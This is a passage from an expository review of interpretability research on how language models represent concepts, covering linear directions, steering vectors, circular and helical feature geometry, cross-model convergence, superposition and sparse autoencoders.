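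This makes each claim testable but less general. Nobody can conclude from a list of successes that the next concept will also be a direction, and Lee and colleagues say that no theory yet predicts which concepts will be.

Even the strong form is harder to refute than it seems. A reader of Smith's essay objected that existing methods cannot distinguish a network that does not use directions from one whose directions people cannot interpret. Smith replied that a structure that clearly has a function in the network but does not break down into independent directions would be evidence against the strong form. In a later review, Smith wrote that the essay's title should have said "is wrong".

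It may be more useful to ask how much of a network's activity is linear. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates this without naming concepts first. When a concept gets stronger along a direction, its vector gets longer, so the change points the same way as the vector. When a concept's values lie on a circle around the origin, a small change is at right angles to the vector. The paper estimates the directions in which activations vary near a given point, then splits the activation into a part that lies along those directions and a part that does not. In three language models with three to seven billion weights, most of what a separate tool could interpret as words was in the first, roughly linear part. The exceptions came from tasks with a known curved structure. These results support a fairly generous version of the weak form of the linear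 representation hypothesis, although the split is approximate and the result depends on what the tool can interpret.

### Three meanings of "linear"

So far, "direction" has meant the difference between paired examples, the vector a probe reads and the vector that steering adds. These may not be the same vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, defined each separately and worked out how the three are related.

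"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" starts from the last step of a language model. The model has a vector $h$ for the text so far and an output vector $u_k$ for each word $k$, and the probability that the next word is $k$ is proportional to $e^{h \cdot u_k}$. The paper defines a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the sex of the person in "king" and "queen".

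**Subspace.** The differences $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$, $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$ and so on are all positive multiples of one vector $w$.

**Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept from $h$. This follows from the subspace version in one line, because dividing two probabilities cancels everything they have in common:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}) = a\,(h \cdot w), \qquad a > 0$$

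**Intervention** adds a vector $v$ to $h$ to change the concept without changing others. By the same equation, this changes the log ratio by $a\,(v \cdot w)$. So $v \cdot w$ has to be positive, and the dot product of $v$ with the vector of every other concept that can vary independently has to be zero.

The last condition means that the best vector for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering it. Suppose a model's score for "female" over "male" is the dot product of $h$ with $w_1$ = (1, 0), and its score for French over English is the dot product of $h$ with $w_2$ = (1, 1). Adding $w_1$ to $h$ raises the "female" score by 1, but it also raises the French score by (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, so "king" may turn into "reine" instead of "queen". Adding (1, −1) raises the "female" score by 1 and leaves the French score unchanged.

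Park and colleagues connect the two kinds of vector by replacing the dot product with another inner product, $\langle x, y\rangle = x^{\top} M y$. They choose the matrix $M$ so that concepts which can vary independently are at right angles, and call the result a causal inner product. They proved that $Mw$ is then the steering vector for the concept with reading vector $w$, provided there are enough independent concepts to span the space. In the example,

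$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M w_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M w_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and each result steers its own concept without touching the other.

Nobody can list every concept in a real model, so Park and colleagues estimate $M$ from the vocabulary. They assume that whether a randomly chosen word is French is almost independent of whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows down $M$ but does not determine it, so they choose the simplest option, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors.

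"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether concepts correspond to directions in the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. For all but the relation between a thing and its parts, pairs of words lined up with a shared direction much better than random pairs did. The French–Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the male–female direction did not. After "Long live the", adding the male–female steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. It did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

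The proof covers only the last layer because it depends on the formula that turns $h$ into word probabilities. In earlier layers, many more steps separate an activation from the output. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, where the theory doesn't apply, and several of the nonlinear ones at the end of the network. Why this happens is an open problem.

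### The same model in different coordinates

Choosing $M$ is also difficult because training depends only on the model's predictions, which don't determine the angles between its vectors. If we multiply every output vector $u$ by an invertible matrix $A$, and every $h$ by the inverse of $A$'s transpose, all the dot products $h \cdot u$ stay the same. The model then makes exactly the same predictions, but the angles between its vectors can change.

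Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same. If activations change from $h$ to $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe's weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. For example, if $v$ = $w$ = (1, −1) and $A$ doubles the first coordinate, $v$ becomes (2, −1) and $w$ becomes (½, −1). The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8, although the probe's readings stay the same.

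Some findings, such as that a set of concepts occupies two dimensions, hold under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Cosines are preserved only by rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and lengths only by rotations and reflections. Researchers often mix up these different kinds of findings. Yao and colleagues cite a well-known study of how models refuse harmful requests. The study added a difference of means at its original length in one test and used only its direction in another, but reported both as evidence for a single "refusal direction".

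Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model's angles are facts about it, since it has only one set of weights. But these facts are established only for that training run until someone shows that they recur in others. The causal inner product avoids the problem in the last layer, because the covariance matrix changes with the output vectors and the two changes cancel.

### How much near-orthogonality proves

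Park and colleagues found that most pairs of independent concepts in LLaMA-2 were almost at right angles under their inner product. This sounds like evidence that the model keeps the concepts apart, but random vectors do the same. Take one vector of length 1 as the first axis of a $d$-dimensional space, and pick a second at random. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The cosine between the two vectors is the first coordinate, which gives it a typical size of

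$$|\cos\theta| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In LLaMA-2, $d$ is 4,096 and the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) criticized a follow-up by Park's group on categories such as mammals and animals, arguing that its orthogonality results are trivially true in high dimensions. They also replaced the trained output vectors with random ones, applied the same inverse-covariance step, and found the same geometry.

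This criticism removes only one piece of the evidence. If the output vectors were random, the difference between the vectors for king and queen would be nearly orthogonal to the difference between those for man and woman, but in LLaMA-2 the two differences line up. The exceptions to orthogonality also make sense, because they occur between related concepts, such as two verb concepts or two language pairs. In a space this large, orthogonality between two directions is hardly informative, but similarity is, since a cosine of 0.3 would be 19 times the typical random value.

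Nearly orthogonal directions let a layer store many more concepts than it has units. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that the number of concepts a layer can store, and still read with dot products, can grow exponentially with the number of units. However, only a limited number can be active at once, because their overlaps interfere with the readings. In a layer with 4,096 units, if 100 other concepts are present at strength 1 along random directions, the reading of any one concept will be off by about √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. With 4,000 present, the error would be about as large as the signal.

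### Steering and natural states

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether a steering vector that changes what a model does also puts the model into the state it would naturally be in if the vector's concept were present. A Qwen model was tested on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model on translating English words into Spanish.

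Each correct prompt contained ten solved examples and a new word. A matching shuffled prompt had the same words with the answers swapped, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". Shih and colleagues built a steering vector by averaging, over 45 correct prompts, the outputs of the attention components that helped most with the task. They then tried to make the model solve the task on 64 new shuffled prompts. If the vector recreates the natural state, copying the activation from the correct prompt into the same layer should work as well, and the vector should also work when its length does not exceed that of the difference between the two prompts' activations.

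The table shows how much each edit favoured the right answer. Every edit was at the last word of the prompt. A score of 1 equals the effect of copying the correct prompt's activations into the chosen layer and every later one.

| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector, full length | 54% | 82% |

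Both predictions failed. The vector that worked was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, which Shih and colleagues had built from related activations or another task, worked at least as well as the right one. In Llama, only the right one worked.

Shih and colleagues tested one layer and one task per model, and chose both because steering worked well there. The natural state may also be spread over several layers or words. The shuffled examples are still in the prompt, and later layers can still use them, which may be why copying a single activation has so little effect.

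Other edits do behave like a change of state. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then flipped a single bit of the state, one that depended on the order of the moves, in the model's activations and left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. Similarly, after the Othello edits, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

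Bigelow and colleagues offer a more favourable account of ordinary steering. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist answering yes-or-no questions, and steered it towards or away from the persona at the same time. The odds that it answered in character followed a simple rule:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b + a\,m + c\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

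Here $m$ is the strength of steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Steering shifts the model's starting assumption, and each example adds evidence. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the rule's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The rule describes only the model's answers, so the steering vector may produce them through activations the model would never reach without steering.

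## The shapes concepts take, and whether other networks and brains share them

A single direction can represent a concept that has two values, such as lending versus giving, or one that varies by degree. Many concepts have more structure. Mammals include dogs and whales and are themselves animals, the days of the week form a cycle, and 27 is close to 28 but shares its last digit with 37. This structure can appear as shapes that span several dimensions of activation space.

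### Categories and subcategories

Unlike "female", "animal" has no opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for a vector that has the same dot product with the output vector of every animal word. Adding it to the activations raises the scores of "dog" and "tiger" equally, so animals become more likely while the odds between the two stay the same.

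Mammal, bird, fish and reptile each have such a vector. Park and colleagues represent the choice between them as a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are these vectors. Four corners usually form a tetrahedron, and every point inside it is a weighted average of the corners.

Hierarchies correspond to right angles:

$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

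Narrowing "animal" to "mammal" then adds something new without changing how strongly "animal" is present. Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by kind.

As mentioned earlier, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same right angles with random output vectors, so they are weak evidence. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Give "dog", "whale", "robin" and "eagle" vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, as random vectors nearly are, and let each category's vector be the average of its words:

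- animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)
- mammal = (½, ½, 0, 0)
- mammal − animal = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The dot product of the first and last vectors is zero. It would also be zero if we called the dog and the robin "mammals", because the result depends only on one list of words containing the other. Lee and colleagues add that replacing "animal" with a random vector $r$ proves little, even though the right angle disappears. In a space with many dimensions, $v_{\text{mammal}} \cdot r$ is close to zero, so $r \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - r)$ is about $-\lVert r\rVert^2$, which can't be zero.

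A better test is whether a hierarchy can be recovered from the geometry without supplying it first. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes concepts by their positions along attribute directions and uses these positions to infer which concepts include others. For WordNet's animals, the inferences reached an F1 score of 77.1 in a LLaMA model, where 100 would mean no false inclusions and no missed ones. They consistently beat a random baseline. The method returned "avian" as the nearest concept that covers both "sparrow" and "robin".

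Models may not need any special mechanism to learn this structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* observes that words close together in WordNet also occur together more often. It proves that, under mild conditions, the main components of word vectors then separate broad branches first and finer ones later, much as in the networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed. The same pattern appears in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. The training task may also contribute to the polytopes. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) relates them to neural collapse, in which a network that learns to classify moves its categories to the corners of a regular shape at the last layer.

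*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes steering a model towards a different parent category from showing that the edit fits the rest of the hierarchy. Tests of interventions on hierarchies should check both. For example, if an edit makes the model treat Babe Ruth as a tennis player instead of a baseball player, the model should still treat him as an athlete.

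### A circle for the days of the week

A two-dimensional representation can combine two separate concepts, such as latitude and longitude. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues therefore defined a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that either vary independently or never occur together. By grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders, they found circular representations of the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

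A circle suits arithmetic on days. If Monday is day 0, day $d$ lies at

$$c(d) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

and adding three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, about 154.3°. One matrix performs it for every day:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} -0.901 & -0.434 \\ 0.434 & -0.901 \end{pmatrix}$$

Friday is day 4, at (−0.901, −0.434). Multiplying by $R$ gives (1, 0), which is Monday. If the days lay on a line, adding three would take Friday past Sunday, and the network would need another rule to return to the start of the week.

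Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, the answer depended on the angle of the new point. GPT-2 has the same circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

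### A helix for numbers

Numbers combine a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers below 100. They modelled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a \approx C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \left(a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \dots\right)$$

with $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100, where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. A line plus one circle would make an ordinary helix, or corkscrew, and this generalised one has four circles. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even, and the one with period 10 tracks the last digit.

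To add 27 and 35, a model could start seven tenths of the way round the period-10 circle and rotate by another five tenths. That makes twelve tenths, which is the same position as two tenths, so the answer ends in 2. The slower circle and the line indicate the number's size. Because both numbers vary, one fixed matrix can't perform every rotation. The network needs something equivalent to

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

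In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for the two numbers being added to the last position of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a prompt with the wrong first number and inserted the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.34, and inserting a polynomial fitted to the activations raised it by 3.09.

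The helix worked less well for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, where a general-purpose summary of the activations did better. Kantamneni and Tegmark also couldn't isolate the step in which the MLPs combine the two helices, so the idea that the MLPs use the trigonometric identity to do this remains a hypothesis.

### Llama adds months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out months, rather than rotating the circle that models have for them. Asked which month comes six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same machinery it uses for other sums, and then converts 14 to February.

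When Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the corresponding part from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never named a month. The order in which representations appear across layers supports the same conclusion. At the last position of the prompt, the answer emerges at layer 18, but a circular arrangement of months only becomes reliably readable in layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, they instead found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and 28 units that add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

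This also explains some of the model's mistakes. When it wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", the copied activation still produced the correct sum, 30, in 63% of interventions, so the addition had worked but the conversion back to a month had failed.

The earlier interventions on the weekday circle still show that a model can use a point on the circle to identify which day a question mentions, but they don't show that it finds the answer by rotating that point.

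### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the weekday circle represents time, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found hints of this in Mistral 7B, where "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tests the idea in three models and reports its main results for Llama-3.1-8B.

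They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved the model's activation around it at layer 2. The output hardly changed while the activation was near a day's average, and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, so an experiment on late layers alone can make separate states look continuous.

Clock times shifted the activations around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much as clock times did. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activations halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance along a direction that pointed off the ring made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

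When the text was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved from Monday's position towards the centre of the ring, not into the gap between Monday and Tuesday. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words mainly shifted the activations for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

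Llama therefore seems to represent the days of the week as seven separate states in a circular order. But each day's name is a single word in the model's vocabulary, and the scores for those words account for much of the step pattern. Days are also discrete, so concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, could behave differently.

### Related meanings, related directions

Many concepts have no calendar or number system to give them a shape, but people still associate them with one another. For example, most people who find something beautiful also find it good. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares such associations with the angles between directions in Llama and Qwen models.

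In a survey, 1,750 people rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and free–unfree. Averaging the differences within ten pairs of opposites gave a direction in the model for each of 32 scales. The words' positions along these directions correlated with people's ratings on every scale, with correlations from about 0.3 to more than 0.8. Scales that people used similarly also had similar directions in the model.

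The three main components accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 directions in a small Llama model and more than 33% in a large one, compared with the 9% expected if the directions were all at right angles. Psychologists have long found that human ratings also reduce to three main dimensions: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). The model's first component matched evaluation well, but the other two matched the human dimensions only when all three were compared together as a space.

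Yao and colleagues pointed out that the angles depend on the choice of coordinates, so the steering results are stronger evidence. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed the activations at a word such as "piano" towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call a piano soft. The closer two directions were, the larger the side effect. The side effects were much smaller in the large model, but so were the intended effects.

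### How well current methods recover the shapes

Most of these experiments began with a guess about the shape. In *MaxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods of finding a concept's representation across six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four models. They picked random points from the shape each method found, blended each point into the model's activations and read the resulting text. A good representation of "animal" should make the model write fluently about many different animals while still following its instructions. A language model graded each of these qualities from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades, so a single low grade reduces it sharply.

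In the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the two single-direction methods averaged 1.04 and 0.68, while methods that fit a flat subspace of up to 16 dimensions averaged between 1.54 and 1.59. The flat subspaces pass through the concept's average activation, while the single directions start from zero. The flat subspaces did much worse when they also had to start from zero, so their extra dimensions explain little of the gap.

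For days, the benchmark also included a closed curve through the seven averages:

| Model | Best single direction | Best flat subspace | Curve | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.33 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.73 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.80 |

The curve was clearly better than a flat subspace in one model, clearly worse in another and about equal in the third. Telling the model to write about days worked better than every other method in two of the three. Knowing that the days form a circle therefore gives little practical advantage, as one would expect if the stretches between the days are empty.

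Because sparse autoencoders are designed to find directions, they also cut a circle into pieces, even if no piece has a meaning of its own. Mackey and colleagues showed this in a small network that they trained both to add numbers modulo 53, where counting returns to 0 after 52, and to reproduce a list of eight values. The network stored the numbers on two circles and the eight values along straight directions. A sparse autoencoder with 28 directions used 22 to cover the surface that the two circles form together and six for the values. Someone who studied one of the 22 alone could easily mistake it for a concept.

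Their split of each activation into a straight and a curved part, described earlier for language models, distinguished the two kinds. The network could still reproduce the values with only the straight part, but it added no better than chance. With only the curved part, it added perfectly but reproduced the values badly. This network had enough dimensions to keep everything at right angles, and its circles were almost perfect, so the separation may be less clean in a language model.

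### Definitions, prototypes and conceptual spaces

The shapes concepts take in neural networks bear on three theories of how concepts are organised. The definitional theory says that a concept consists of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For the concept of a bachelor, the conditions are being unmarried and being a man. Prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, says that a concept centres on typical examples and that membership comes in degrees. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors argued in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that concepts are regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. He proposed that natural properties are convex regions, so any shade between two reds is also red.

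Nested categories are the structure most like a definition. If the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus an independent component, it resembles a definition that names a broader kind and a distinguishing feature. The lattice results also represent concepts as combinations of attributes. But the evidence that the added component is at right angles to the "animal" vector is weak, and the categories came from WordNet, which already sorts words into nested categories.

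Appapogu and colleagues see the importance of a concept's average activation as some indirect evidence for prototypes. In Gemma-3-1B, random points scattered in all directions around this average scored 1.39, higher than either single-direction method. The same approach did substantially worse in the other three models. Also, any set of activations has an average, whether or not the concept has a prototype. A more direct test would check whether "penguin" lies further than "robin" from the centre of "bird", and whether the model is less certain that a penguin is a bird.

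The scales that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied look most like a conceptual space, since words have graded positions on them and the scales relate to one another much as they do for people. The number helix also resembles one, because numbers left out of the fitting still lie in the right positions on it. The weekdays resemble one less, because the points between two days don't represent times between them.

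Gärdenfors also showed how his theory can include prototypes. If each point in the space is assigned to the nearest prototype, the resulting regions are convex. For seven evenly spaced prototypes on a circle, these regions are wedges that meet at the centre. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a stable zone extending inwards and outwards from each day and less stable zones in between. For weekdays, prototypes within a conceptual space are therefore a better match than a definition or a continuous circle. None of these studies mapped a concept such as returning something or having a purpose, so it is unclear which theory would suit those.

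### Do different networks share the structure?

GPT-2, Mistral and Llama represent the days of the week as a circle, and GPT-J, Pythia and Llama represent numbers as a helix, so neither shape is unique to one network. Both shapes could still come from patterns in the text that all these models learned from.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that such similarities arise because networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images. Two networks have different coordinates, so their vectors can't be compared directly. The researchers instead compared which items each network places close together. For each picture and its caption, they found the nearest other pictures in an image model and the nearest other captions in a language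 model, then counted how many of these neighbours corresponded. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong or weak agreement.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used the hypothesis to translate vectors between text models. Their program received vectors from two models, with no texts in common between the two sets. It learned to map both sets into a common space, so that translated vectors resembled real ones from the other model and a vector translated there and back returned to its starting point. For some pairs of models, the cosine between a translated vector and the other model's actual vector for the same text reached 0.92. A match this close would be impossible if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways.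 However, all the models had learned from text, so the match could come from shared patterns in language rather than a shared model of the world.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) questioned how similarity between networks is measured in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger networks can score higher by chance, because wider layers inflate some similarity measures and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which item in one network corresponded to which item in the other, recalculated the scores to estimate the chance level, and kept only the similarity above it.

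After this correction, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations largely disappeared. Representations still matched in which items were neighbours, even between images and text, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Two networks may therefore both place a robin near a sparrow but arrange the whole space of animals differently. This weakens the case for a common global geometry, although particular shapes, such as the weekday circle, can still recur across models.

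### Abstract concepts in the brain

Brains offer a comparison with a system that did not learn by predicting text. In *Neural Representations of Abstract Concepts* (2020), Vargas and Just used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, while people thought about 28 abstract concepts such as ethics and causality. A classifier learned the activity pattern for each concept and then ranked all 28 as candidates for a new pattern. If the correct concept has rank $r$, the rank accuracy is

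$$1 - \frac{r-1}{27}$$

so guessing gives 0.5 on average. The classifier reached 0.82 when it learned and was tested on the same person, which puts the correct concept about sixth on average. When it learned from other people, it reached 0.74, or about eighth. People's patterns for abstract concepts therefore have a good deal in common, but the classifier was still far from identifying the exact concept every time.

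Vargas and Just found three dimensions underlying the patterns: how far a concept depends on words, whether it concerns something outside or inside the person, and whether it has social content. These differ from evaluation, potency and activity, the three dimensions that summarise people's ratings of words, so the shared number isn't evidence that brains and language models share a structure. The two sets also come from different concepts and measurements. To compare brains and models properly, researchers would need to present the same concepts to people and models and test the match against chance, as Gröger and colleagues did for pairs of networks.

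## Whether single neurons stand for concepts

Every direction and shape described so far involves many units at once. A simpler way to search for concepts is to look at one unit at a time. In a transformer, this usually means the hidden units of the MLPs, which researchers call neurons. A neuron reads the residual stream, computes an activation and adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by that activation. The output of an MLP is the sum over its neurons,

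$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its fixed vector.

Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary, the coordinates of the neurons matter because each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45° to (√2, 0), then apply the function and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. Rotating the neurons' coordinates therefore changes what the network computes, so training may favor lining concepts up with neurons.

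### The cat-and-car neuron

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several things that have no obvious connection. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, nobody could find a feature shared by cats and cars that would explain these responses, so the neuron seemed to represent two unrelated features.

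The activation of such a neuron is ambiguous by itself. If one neuron responded both to handing something over and to bad weather, we would need to look at other neurons to tell which of the two a text was about. Such a neuron is also hard to describe. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that methods which ask for a single description of each neuron produce vague generalisations.

### Three features in two dimensions

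Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that features share neurons because a network needs to represent more features than it has neurons. This sharing is called superposition. It causes only occasional mix-ups because most features are absent from most inputs, just as few sentences mention bridges.

Their toy model squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and tries to recover the list:

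$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

Suppose there are three equally important features and only two dimensions. We can point the features 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The dot product of any two is −½, and this is the interference between them. With $b$ = 0, the model recovers the features as follows:

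| Features present | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First and second | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | ½ |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

A feature that occurs alone comes back perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference. Errors only arise when features occur together.

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average errors are

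$$\text{sharing: } \tfrac{3}{2}p^2(1+p), \qquad \text{dropping one: } p(1-p)$$

where the model that drops a feature always guesses its average, $p$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below ⅓. When each feature is present 1% of the time, the error from sharing is 65 times smaller, since it takes two rare events at once to cause a mistake. When each is present half the time, sharing is more than twice as bad. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the interference between two features can be much smaller than ½.

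Both units in this example are polysemantic. The first has an activation of 1 for the first feature and −½ for each of the others. But a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of two features that point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units respond to both features, although the features are at right angles and don't interfere. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it represents a single concept that the researcher hasn't recognised. In a discussion of that post, a reader imagined a neuron that tracks entropy. It would respond both to heat and to two gases mixing, so someone who had never heard of entropy would call it polysemantic.

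### Sparse autoencoders

If a network uses superposition, its neurons are the wrong place to look for concepts, and researchers have to recover the overlapping directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that attempts this. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and collect its activation vectors $x$ at one layer. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, an encoder then turns each vector into a much longer list of numbers:

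$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

A decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions, one for each entry in the list:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

In the classic version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

while keeping each direction $d_j$ at length 1. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second makes every active entry costly, so the autoencoder learns to explain each vector with only a few.

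The example of three features in two dimensions shows why the penalty helps. A dictionary with the directions right, left, up and down can rebuild every vector in the plane. To rebuild (−½, √3/2), it needs left at strength ½ and up at strength 0.87, a total of 1.37. A dictionary with the three true directions needs only one entry, at strength 1. Because most inputs contain at most one feature, the penalty favours the true directions.

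In 2023, Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that a human evaluator scored the features much higher for interpretability than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

In 2024, the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

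### Problems with the dictionaries

The features found depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one entry for bridges, where a larger one has separate entries for suspension bridges, railway bridges and the Golden Gate. The method does not determine which set of entries matches the features the model itself uses.

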